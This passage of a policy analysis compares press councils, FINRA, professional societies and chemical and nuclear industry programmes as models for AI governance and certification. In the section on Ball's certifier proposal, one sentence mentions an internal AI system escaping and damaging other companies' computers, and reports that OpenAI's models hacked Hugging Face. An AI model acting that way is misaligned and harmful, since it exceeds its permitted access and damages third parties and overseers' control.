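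Recognition is voluntary. The Press Recognition Panel's *Call for information on the effectiveness and future direction of press regulation* (2025) confirmed that Impress is still the only approved regulator. The large national publishers never joined it. Their trade body, the News Media Association, attacked Impress's funding by Max Mosley, a former motor-racing official who had won a privacy case against the News of the World. The *NMA Statement Following the PRP's Recognition of IMPRESS* also alleged that Impress existed to trigger punitive legal costs against the press.

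### Section 40: a price for staying outside

Those costs came from section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which Parliament passed to give publishers a reason to join a recognised regulator. In English courts the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher that could have joined a recognised regulator but hadn't would normally have paid both sides' costs, even if it won. A court could make an exception if arbitration could not have settled the dispute, or if the result would be unjust. Members would normally not have had to pay a claimant's costs, even if they lost.

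As a simplified example, suppose four people sue a newspaper in one year, each side spends £150,000 on each case, and the paper wins three. If the loser of each case pays both sides' costs, the paper owes £300,000 for the case it lost. Under section 40, with no exceptions, it would pay both sides' costs in all four, or £1.2 million. The £900,000 difference is about five times the yearly levy that Northern & Shell had been unwilling to pay.

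The section could only work if there was a recognised regulator to join, so the recognition of Impress alarmed publishers. It also needed a minister to bring it into force, and none ever did. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024) argued for repealing it. Guy Black, the Lord Black who had announced Northern & Shell's exclusion, told the House of Lords that the section held a gun to the head of the press.

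Publishers were right that the section was coercive. It would have punished a paper for a true story if the subject was willing to sue, and a small paper might have dropped the story as soon as a lawyer's letter arrived. Supporters replied that a paper could avoid this by joining Impress or setting up its own recognised regulator, and that members would gain protection from rich people who use lawsuits to silence reporters. That is a fair answer for a publisher whose only objection to joining is the cost, but not for one that objects in principle to a regulator whose standards come from a Royal Charter, even though changing the Charter takes a two-thirds vote in each House of Parliament.

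Section 40 never took effect, so the claim that it would have ruined newspapers is harder to judge. A government spreadsheet from 2016 estimated its financial effects. According to Inforrm (2024), a media law blog, officials refused a request for the figures behind the warnings of ruin, and answered it only in November 2024, after the Information Commissioner ordered them to.

By then, section 50 of the *Media Act 2024* had repealed that section, with effect from 24 July 2024. The UK government's *Media Bill supporting documents* justified the repeal by the section's possible chilling effect on press freedom. A smaller incentive to join a recognised regulator remains. Under other sections of the 2013 Act, courts can award exemplary damages, which go beyond compensating the victim to punish the defendant, against a publisher that outrageously disregards someone's rights. Members of a recognised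 regulator are generally exempt. Few publishers expect to behave that badly, so the exemption is a weak reason to join.

### Ireland and Australia

Ireland's Defamation Act 2009 offered publishers a milder legal advantage. It created a defence for fair and reasonable publication on a matter of public interest. When deciding whether the defence applied to a member of the Press Council of Ireland, a court should consider, among other things, how far the member had followed the council's code and rulings. A publisher outside the council could get similar credit by showing that it had followed equivalent standards, much as a company that declines the European AI code can prove compliance in its own way.

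The Irish rule never made a paper pay the other side's costs in a case it had won, so it avoided the main objection to section 40. It also rewarded good conduct rather than membership alone, because a member that had ignored the code could not cite its record in its defence. The Irish council had started work in 2008, before the Act, so the law can't fully explain its membership. But Northern & Shell owned half of the Irish Daily Star, which belonged to the Irish council while the company's British papers were outside the PCC. Its partner in the Irish paper may have had its own reasons for wanting to belong.

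In 2012 the Australian Press Council tried to slow departures by requiring publishers to give four years' notice before withdrawing. Around the same time Seven West Media, which publishes The West Australian, left and set up its own complaints body. Its departure shows that a publisher can leave before such a rule binds it. The longer notice period may not have been the reason it left, since the council was also strengthening its funding and powers.

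### When expulsion sets a publisher free

Expulsion is an odd punishment for a press council because it frees the newspaper from having to print rulings against itself, and a paper that behaves worse escapes more rulings. The paper loses a badge, some advice and perhaps an arbitration scheme, whereas a member expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose its competitors' confidential warnings. Complainants lose their remedy just when the council has decided that the paper is a serious offender.

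A council can avoid this by keeping the offender in and fining it, provided the offender can't resign first. IPSO's contract stops members from resigning before the term ends. That is a real improvement on the PCC, which Northern & Shell could leave by giving a few weeks' notice. But the contract works only if IPSO is willing to enforce it. The Media Standards Trust, a charity, raised a similar concern with Leveson in 2012, arguing that a regulator relying on goodwill to keep publishers in would find it difficult to punish them. IPSO's members can still leave when the term ends, and IPSO would be much smaller if a large newspaper group did.

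Long contracts can also discourage publishers from joining, and they do not bind those that never sign. Only an advantage or penalty from outside the council can influence those publishers. Section 40 would have provided one, at a cost to papers that had done nothing wrong, and Ireland's law did so more gently. The Express papers returned to regulation in 2014, after Leveson's report and while section 40 was enacted but not in force. The threat of legislation may well have done more to bring them back than anything they had lost in 2011.

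The PCC's conduct in 2008 suggests another option. It could decide whether an Express article was accurate without Northern & Shell's money or consent, and it continued to do so for over a year. A council can't force an outsider to print a correction, but it can still publish its finding, and other papers may want to report it. However, publishers may stop paying if they see a competitor getting the same treatment for free. A council could address this funding problem by withdrawing the badge and the advice from a publisher that leaves, while still hearing complaints about it. An AI safety body that expelled a developer could similarly exclude it from the members' private exchange while continuing to test its public models and publish the results.

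## Professional bodies: when exclusion costs a livelihood

A newspaper that loses its place in a press council can keep publishing, while a stockbroking firm that FINRA expels has to stop trading. Professional societies fall in between, because a doctor may be free to practise without joining one but still lose patients, income or the use of a hospital. American courts let most associations run their own affairs, but they examine an exclusion more closely when it threatens someone's livelihood.

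### FINRA, which brokers must join

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit corporation. Its members' fees and fines fund it, and it gets no federal money. Yet with few exceptions, a firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities in the United States.

Judge Millett traced the history of self-regulation by American securities brokers in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1791 a group of New York traders agreed on fourteen rules and barred anyone who broke them from trading with the rest. By 1817 their successors had a constitution that allowed for a hearing before expulsion. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to supervise the exchanges. Four years later it let brokers who traded elsewhere form associations to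 police themselves under the SEC's supervision, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory for nearly all of them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is now the only such association, so a firm it turns away has no other to join.

To join FINRA, a new firm must show enough capital, the right licences, competent supervisors and proper records. FINRA also considers the disciplinary history of the people behind the firm. Federal law disqualifies firms for certain misconduct, including a serious criminal conviction in the past ten years or expulsion by another self-regulatory body. A disqualified firm can still ask FINRA to let it join or remain a member.

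FINRA can censure, fine or suspend a member, order it to stop a practice, or expel it. A panel of three usually hears the case. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, a FINRA hearing officer chairs the panel, and the other two members come mainly from a pool of people who work or used to work in the industry. Leveson objected to editors judging editors because there were so few of them. That objection is weaker here, since there are thousands of brokerage firms and a panellist may never have dealt with the accused.

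A firm that loses can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that reviews disciplinary and membership decisions. According to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council*, the penalty is on hold during this appeal. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which examines the record afresh and can change or cancel the penalty, and after that to a federal appeals court.

### Expulsion before the government has looked

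In August 2019 FINRA charged Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City firm, over its treatment of customers. Alpine had replaced an account fee of $100 a year with one of $5,000 a month, a 600-fold increase. A FINRA panel found that it had also seized customers' securities and improperly withdrawn more than $600,000 to pay an affiliated company. The panel ordered Alpine to leave FINRA, compensate customers and stop charging the fees.

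Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold but left the order about fees in force. FINRA then accused the firm of breaking that order more than 35,000 times and collecting over $4 million, and began a faster proceeding to expel Alpine immediately. By then Alpine was suing FINRA, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional.

Under the fast procedure, an expulsion took effect as soon as FINRA issued its decision, and the SEC could review it only afterwards. In November 2024 the appeals court held that this was probably unlawful. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can give a private body a regulatory role only if a government agency keeps the power to approve, reject or modify its decisions. The SEC formally had that power, but a firm with no other business would probably have closed before the SEC used it. The firm could ask for a delay, but had to meet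 a demanding test, and the SEC sometimes took weeks or months to answer. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed.

The court did not restrict the milder penalties, because FINRA can return a fine or withdraw a censure if the SEC later disagrees. Its ruling was also preliminary and covered only fast expulsions. Judge Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding. The majority replied that FINRA was enforcing its own rules against a member, and that exchanges had held hearings and imposed fines long before Congress was involved. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law (*Finra Likely to Amend Expulsion Practices in Wake of Ruling*) that FINRA had narrowly avoided a worse outcome.

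When an expulsion must be reviewed before it takes effect, a firm that really is cheating its customers can carry on in the meantime. The court pointed out that the SEC could still bring its own case against Alpine, and that customers could look up the firm's record on BrokerCheck, a public database. The database helps only customers who think to check it, so protecting customers depends heavily on how quickly the SEC acts.

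In March 2025 FINRA's appeals council upheld the expulsion in the original case and ordered Alpine to pay customers more than $802,000. Less than two weeks earlier, Chief Justice John Roberts had refused to block FINRA's enforcement, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025). The council put its order on hold until the SEC could review it (InvestmentNews, *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities*, 2025). Alpine's appeal was before the SEC that July.

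On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's constitutional case. FINRA changed its rules the same day, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. The change delays fast expulsions so the SEC can review them first. FINRA (2025) says the delay also applies to some membership cancellations and to some refusals to let a disqualified firm remain a member.

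FINRA still expels firms. In June 2026 it expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm with nine brokers, for churning, or trading excessively in a customer's account to earn commissions. But the firm had agreed to a settlement, and Kelly (2026), in *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*, described the firm as already "dead in the water", so expulsion can't have done it much further harm.

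Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards authority modelled on FINRA. They could copy FINRA's rulebook, inspections and hearings by themselves, but not the federal law that makes expulsion severe by barring expelled brokers from trading. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer expelled from the new authority could continue to train and sell models.

### A suspended surgeon

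Donald Austin was a neurosurgeon and a member of the American Association of Neurological Surgeons, which no surgeon has to join. He testified for a patient who was suing another member, Dr Ditmore, after a neck operation left her with a paralysed vocal cord. Austin told the court most neurosurgeons would agree that carelessness must have caused her injury. The jury found for Ditmore in 1995. Ditmore complained to the association, and in 1997 it suspended Austin for six months for irresponsible testimony.

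Austin's income from testifying fell by 65%, from more than $220,000 a year to about $77,000. He resigned from the association and sued it for damages.

Posner (2001), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected Austin's claim in *Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons*. Under Illinois law, a member can challenge an association's discipline as unfair only if it harms an "important economic interest". Posner took this to mean at least the person's main source of income. Austin was still a practising surgeon, and testifying was a sideline. He had also received notice and a full hearing, with a lawyer, before members who had no part in the dispute, so he would probably have lost even if the court had reviewed the procedure.

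The evidence against Austin was strong. He had performed only 25 to 30 operations of this kind in more than 30 years, while Ditmore had performed 700, with one such injury. Neither of the two articles he relied on supported his claim, and he had not asked other surgeons whether they agreed with him.

His argument about bias was better. The association had received very few complaints about expert testimony, but all of them concerned members who had testified for patients. Posner thought this was natural, since a surgeon whom a colleague has called negligent has a reason to complain, while an expert on the patient's side usually doesn't. That explains the pattern without any bad faith, but testifying against a fellow member is still riskier than testifying for one. An AI body that relied on its members' complaints might have a similar problem, because they would mostly report conduct that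 hurt them and might overlook conduct that hurt only the public.

Posner also doubted that Austin could have recovered most of his losses even if the suspension had been unlawful. Lawyers had stopped hiring him partly because they had learned something true about his testimony, and the law doesn't compensate people for that. Austin's membership, which he had mentioned in court, made him more believable, so the association had good reason to act when he misused it. If an association's findings are false, the member can sue for defamation. By this reasoning, an AI body that publishes an accurate finding about a member takes a smaller legal risk than the member's lost sales might suggest.

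### Two refused applications

At first, courts intervened mostly on behalf of expelled members, who already had rights under the association's rules. Applicants had no such rights, and for a long time courts rarely helped them. The California Supreme Court later traced the change in that state to its 1944 ruling that a union could not arbitrarily deny full membership to African-American workers. In New Jersey, the change came in 1961 with a doctor's case.

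The Middlesex County Medical Society made Italo Falcone an associate member in 1953 but refused him full membership in 1956. He had a degree in osteopathy, a separate branch of medical training that the American Medical Association then opposed. He also had a medical degree from Milan, and New Jersey had licensed him to practise medicine and surgery without restriction. He met every requirement in the society's written by-laws, but its ethics committee also applied an unwritten rule that members must have studied for four years at a college the association approved. Falcone had spent only seven months at Milan, which gave him credit for his earlier studies.

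Two hospitals then dropped Falcone, because hospitals in the area accepted only doctors who belonged to the society. He couldn't practise surgery or obstetrics properly without a hospital. The society argued that it was a voluntary organisation and could choose its own members. Jacobs (1961), writing for the state's highest court in *Falcone v. Middlesex Co. Medical Soc*, held that because the society controlled access to the hospitals, it had to use its power reasonably, for the benefit of the profession and the public. He found that applying the unwritten rule to a fully qualified doctor did nothing to raise medical standards. The court ordered the society to admit Falcone.

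Leon Pinsker, a Californian orthodontist, had less at stake. He could practise without joining the orthodontists' societies, but they were widely recognised as the only professional bodies that set standards in the field. He applied in 1959. The local committee suspected he shared patients with his partner, a licensed dentist who lacked the postgraduate training the societies required, and turned him down. After he asked why, the committee reopened his application. Its only new evidence was a conversation its secretary had with two orthodontists while waiting for lunch. They said at least one of Pinsker's colleagues was still at the practice, which did not show that the colleague was still treating Pinsker's patients. The committee rejected him again in January 1961 without asking for his side.

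In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists*, Tobriner (1974), writing for the California Supreme Court, held that the orthodontic societies could keep their rule against sharing patients but had to reconsider Pinsker's application under a fair procedure. The trial court had heard both sides and found that he had broken the rule, but Tobriner did not accept this as a substitute. He reasoned that the societies had to hear Pinsker themselves because they had the expertise and the discretion. The ruling came more than 15 years after Pinsker first applied and gave him only the right to another decision.

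### What courts ask for

The two cases suggest that a body whose membership matters should publish its criteria, tell applicants what counts against them, let them answer before it decides, and base its decision on reasons that serve its purpose. The requirement to publish criteria has the least support. Jacobs did not say that every unwritten rule was invalid, and Tobriner allowed the societies to rely on an ambiguous rule because they had explained it to Pinsker.

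Tobriner said that an association could hear an applicant in person or in writing, depending on the issue, and did not have to hold anything like a trial. He also allowed the societies to demand more training than the state did, and to exempt existing members from a requirement they imposed on new ones. An AI body could likewise raise its safety standards for newcomers while keeping its founders under the old ones. Such an exemption may be reasonable for dentists, who learn from years of practice and professional meetings, but it is harder to defend for AI companies, because an established developer with outdated safeguards may be more dangerous than a newcomer.

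States also disagree about how much a person must stand to lose before a court will intervene. Pinsker would probably have lost in Illinois, where courts generally hold that exclusion from an optional body does not injure an important economic interest. A company that the Frontier Model Forum turned down could still sell its models, so an Illinois court would probably not intervene. A California court might, if it thought the forum had a unique position in the industry. Competition law gives a company a separate way to challenge exclusion by its rivals.

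Even where the law doesn't require a hearing, an association can choose to delay a penalty while a member challenges it. In *Brandner v. American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*, another case under Illinois law, a surgeon sued before his suspension began, and the academy agreed to postpone it until the litigation ended. FINRA, by contrast, didn't routinely delay its expedited expulsions for outside review until after a court ruling.

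### Licensed certifiers for AI developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), published in April 2025, proposes a system for AI that combines optional membership with a substantial legal benefit. A legislature would set up a government commission to license private certifiers, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose to apply to a certifier, which would audit them once a year. Ball drew on an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

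A certified developer would be protected from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over injury or loss, when someone else misused its model. If a criminal used the model to defraud people, the victims could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an internal system that escaped and damaged other companies' computers, so it probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face.

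Ball defends this protection by arguing that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes its customers commit. He also argues that lawsuits would let judges and juries who lack technical expertise set the industry's first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. But the protection could weaken developers' incentive to prevent misuse, since they would no longer risk having to pay for it. The certifier's audits would have to provide that incentive instead, and victims of misuse might get nothing from the developer.

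Ball considers two compromises. The law could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Or it could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Either would help victims but make certification less valuable, and Ball accepts that the second might lead some developers not to seek certification. It would also give certified developers less to lose by breaking the rules.

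### Refusing or dropping a developer

A certifier could withdraw protection from a developer that fails to comply, but the proposal sets out no hearing or appeal for a developer that a certifier refuses or drops. It does better on the other requirements, because certifiers would publish their standards and the commission would have to focus on physical harm and loss of property.

How much fairness a court would demand depends on what certification is worth. A developer without it could still sell its models and would face the same lawsuits as before, so its position would resemble Austin's. But Ball expects that the reputation certification brings may matter more to companies than an ordinary fine. If hospitals and banks bought only certified models, or insurers refused to cover uncertified developers, a developer refused certification would be in a position more like Falcone's.

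The ruling on Alpine also suggests that a federal version of the scheme would probably need to let the commission review a private certifier's individual decisions, because the certifier would be deciding who gets a benefit created by statute. The proposal lets the commission investigate certified companies and revoke certifiers' licences, but it doesn't say that a developer can ask the commission to restore its certificate.

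The review might not have to come first, because losing legal protection for a few months is less drastic than having to close. Suppose a certifier drops a developer in March, a customer uses the developer's model for fraud in April, and the commission decides in June that the certifier was wrong. If the law restores protection only from June, the developer could face large claims over the April fraud because of the certifier's mistake. The legislature should instead restore protection from the date the developer was dropped, so that the developer loses little. It should also require the certifier to give a developer written reasons and a short time to reply before dropping it.

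### Shopping for a mild certifier

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they keep costs down and try new methods. Critics can object that developers would choose the most lenient one. FINRA's members can't do that because FINRA has no competitors.

His main answer is collective punishment. If the commission finds a certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier covers loses its protection. A careful company would then avoid a lax certifier, since it could lose its own protection because of another client's accident.

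Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is and how long its effects last. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a company $20 million a year, and legal protection is worth $100 million a year. If revocation would leave the company unprotected for a full year, the company would still save money by choosing the lenient certifier unless it expected at least a 1-in-5 chance of revocation each year. If it could find a new certifier within six months, that threshold would rise to 2 in 5. Few regulators revoke licences that often. The commission would also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered several of the largest developers, because doing so would expose all of them to lawsuits.

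Collective punishment is also hard to reconcile with the fairness that courts required in Pinsker's case. A developer that had met every standard would lose its protection because of a dispute between the commission and its certifier, with no charge of its own to answer. The commission could give such developers a few months to find a new certifier, but this would make choosing a lax one in the first place less risky.

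Competition between certifiers does give applicants some protection, because a developer that one certifier treated unfairly could try another, whereas Falcone had no alternative. However, a developer with a dangerous model could also try another certifier. A public register of refusals and withdrawals, like BrokerCheck, would let the next certifier see what the last one had found. The developer should be able to respond before an entry appears, and a new certifier that reaches a different conclusion should have to explain why publicly.

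## Responsible Care: a chemical industry programme before and after outside audits

Ball's proposal relies on outside certifiers to keep AI developers careful. The American chemical industry provides some evidence on whether this works. Its trade association ran a safety programme for about fifteen years without compulsory audits and then introduced them. Economists have compared members' pollution and accidents with those of other chemical companies in both periods.

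In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in West Virginia. Other chemical companies' shares also fell after Bhopal (Lenox 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). According to industry polls that King and Lenox cite, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to improve its own reputation.

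The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members, about 180 firms that made most of the industry's output, all had to adopt the programme. Firms also had reasons other than safety to belong, because the association had been protecting chemical makers from unwelcome regulation since the nineteenth century.

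### Promises without numbers

Responsible Care had six codes, on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and transport, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what procedures firms should have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox pointed out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

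Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first, firms had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the results saw how each firm was doing.

The association gradually became stricter, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging firms to a board committee. From 1998 each member had to choose at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of the codes and show them the ranking.

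Members could also ask for an outside review, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a firm had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The firm owned the report and decided who could see it.

On paper, the association would expel a company that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

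### Members' pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants. The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

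Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small compared with the standard deviation of yearly changes in a company's score, which was about 0.4. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members (13 and 6 when comparing plants instead of companies). They suggested that the programme might have improved non-members' performance more than members', by drawing attention to firms that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its effect on the industry, whose total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

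The slower improvement could also have occurred because the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, rather than because of membership itself. King and Lenox addressed this by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between companies. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

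King and Lenox's evidence on adverse selection is stronger. The firms that joined after 1990 were dirtier than other firms of their kind, as the original members had been. But they found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations, so the mix stayed about the same. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

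Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for the differences between members and non-members in another way, by looking for things that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't have affected pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow then has to do some of what Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining would take less extra work, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly make Dow's plant in Louisiana any cleaner. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change when such pressures lead Dow to join, membership is probably the cause.

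This early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Without the correction, the study found that members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The correction reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In their main estimate, the plausible range for the effect of membership was from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from which firms joined. This supports King and Lenox on adverse selection.

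The version the two economists published in 2013 was more damning. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so such an increase would cancel about four years of reductions.

The difference between the two versions is a reason not to rely heavily on the 15.9%. The method also assumes that improvements at one of a company's plants don't spread to its others. If Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and take it to Louisiana, pressure in New Jersey affects emissions in Louisiana, and the estimate is biased. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce members' emissions in these years. Whether it increased them is still uncertain.

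### Members' accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, again before outside certification became compulsory. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. These figures, from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, include only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The estimated benefit comes from a statistical model in which members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That seems high, even for firms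 with unusually dangerous plants. The estimated benefit was also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Still, the programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Preventing an accident saves the firm money on insurance and lawsuits, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Prevention often depends mainly on senior managers paying attention, which they are more likely to do if the chief executive has to sign a safety report and face other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution may require new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals involved, so a firm could spend a lot and gain little. A voluntary AI body might likewise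 get members to fix a weakness that could embarrass them, but have more trouble getting them to delay a profitable model.

### Trade associations that removed members

In these studies, Responsible Care admitted firms on a promise, let them grade themselves and never expelled anyone. The studies are evidence about admission without a credible threat of removal, so they don't show that every voluntary programme fails.

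Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and linked adverse selection to the absence of explicit sanctions. Pre-existing differences between members and non-members are less of a problem for this kind of study, because its subject is who joins. But the programmes may also differ in other ways that affect who joins, such as what customers demand, and four cases are too few to separate these from the effect of sanctions. Lenox drew on this study and his work with King to argue that programmes with no explicit penalties are prone to both adverse selection and moral hazard.

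Nash had earlier compared the sanctions in four industry codes. The textile makers' code relied on peer pressure, and Responsible Care relied on showing members' results to other members. The codes for forestry companies and chemical distributors allowed expulsion.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, had suspended and removed members. It suspended several companies that missed a deadline for their first self-assessment in 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it removed three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, it removed nine more for refusing them. A company that failed an audit had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second one. By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and found only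 three companies that needed to be audited again.

The distributors could be strict because their suppliers wanted them to be. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, so a distributor with several suppliers faced several different inspections. A single audit through the association could save it trouble and reassure its suppliers. Responsible Care's members were apparently more willing to discipline their business partners than each other. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized chemical companies in which all 16 had begun demanding more of their distributors, and a few had dropped some that fell short.

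The distributors' association removed companies for refusing inspection, which is much easier to prove than unsafe conduct. An AI body could start with the same rule. But the association kept the removed companies' names secret, so a customer might not have known that a distributor had lost its membership. No study had examined whether the distributors' stricter programme made them safer, and Nash called for one.

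### Compulsory certification

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that it would replace the old codes with a new management system and make outside certification compulsory. That October, a vice-president of the programme responded to Lenox's research by citing these changes, in The Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal government report, the research had directly helped improve the programme.

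The old codes had also become less useful, because a firm could do most of what they required just by obeying the law. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but they don't require emissions to be below any particular level.

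The final version of that study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average.

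The comparison can depend on how the change is measured. Suppose emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 70 at a typical member's plant and from 60 to 40 at a typical outsider's. The member has cut 10 tonnes more, but the outsider has made the larger percentage cut, 33% against 30%. Similarly, the main model in the 2013 draft showed some evidence of a larger reduction at members' plants in pounds, but no significant difference in percentage terms. The draft also found hints of an effect in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed longer to work. The final study still found no average effect under several sets of assumptions.

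Certification doesn't seem to have reduced accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. And if Responsible Care had already made members safer in the 1990s, the auditors may have had less left to improve.

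These results suggest that audits alone may not fix a voluntary programme, probably because the auditors were checking the wrong thing. A company can have an excellent system for managing pollution and still set itself an easy goal. The White House accord of September 2026 sets a harder task for AI companies' auditors, who are supposed to judge whether safety controls work. But if the companies' minimum standards are lists of procedures, the audits could have similarly disappointing results.

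### Expulsions and departures

Before certification, some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, according to Nash. A firm that resigns can avoid a public finding against it, and the association avoids a dispute with a former member. But outsiders can't tell whether a firm resigned under pressure or left to save on fees.

It is unclear whether the association has expelled anyone since 2005. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues repeated that the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance, but cited research from 2000, before certification existed. There is no well-known case of an expulsion since then, and no public count of companies that left to avoid the audits.

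Vidovic and colleagues excluded from the draft any plant that moved between the member and non-member groups, to keep the comparison clean. A company that quit to keep auditors out of its plants would therefore have dropped out of the data. The draft could measure whether audits improved the companies that stayed, but not whether audits drove out the worst ones.

Suppose ten members emit 10 tonnes each and two emit 50 tonnes each. If those two leave to avoid an audit, the average member's emissions fall from about 17 tonnes to 10, although no plant has become cleaner. Membership would be a more reliable sign of a clean company, so the audits would have reduced adverse selection without reducing pollution.

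The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% fall in greenhouse gas intensity. It gives no comparison with non-members, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without the programme. Lenox told The Chronicle in 2002 that the whole industry had been getting cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

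An AI body could avoid this uncertainty by publishing when each company left and whether it had an audit due or had failed one. Companies might object to the embarrassment, so the body should write the rule into its membership agreement before anyone wants to leave.

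## The nuclear operators' institute: keeping every firm inside

Like the chemical makers, American nuclear power companies built a safety body for their whole industry and did not rely on expulsion. But they inspected each other far more closely, and a federal regulator and an insurer backed up the inspectors.

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying strict federal ones. That December the companies founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

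### Why every operator had to belong

A nuclear company can lose its business because of an accident at another company's plant. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and Germany gave up nuclear power. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study based on more than a hundred interviews, described American operators as uniting against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

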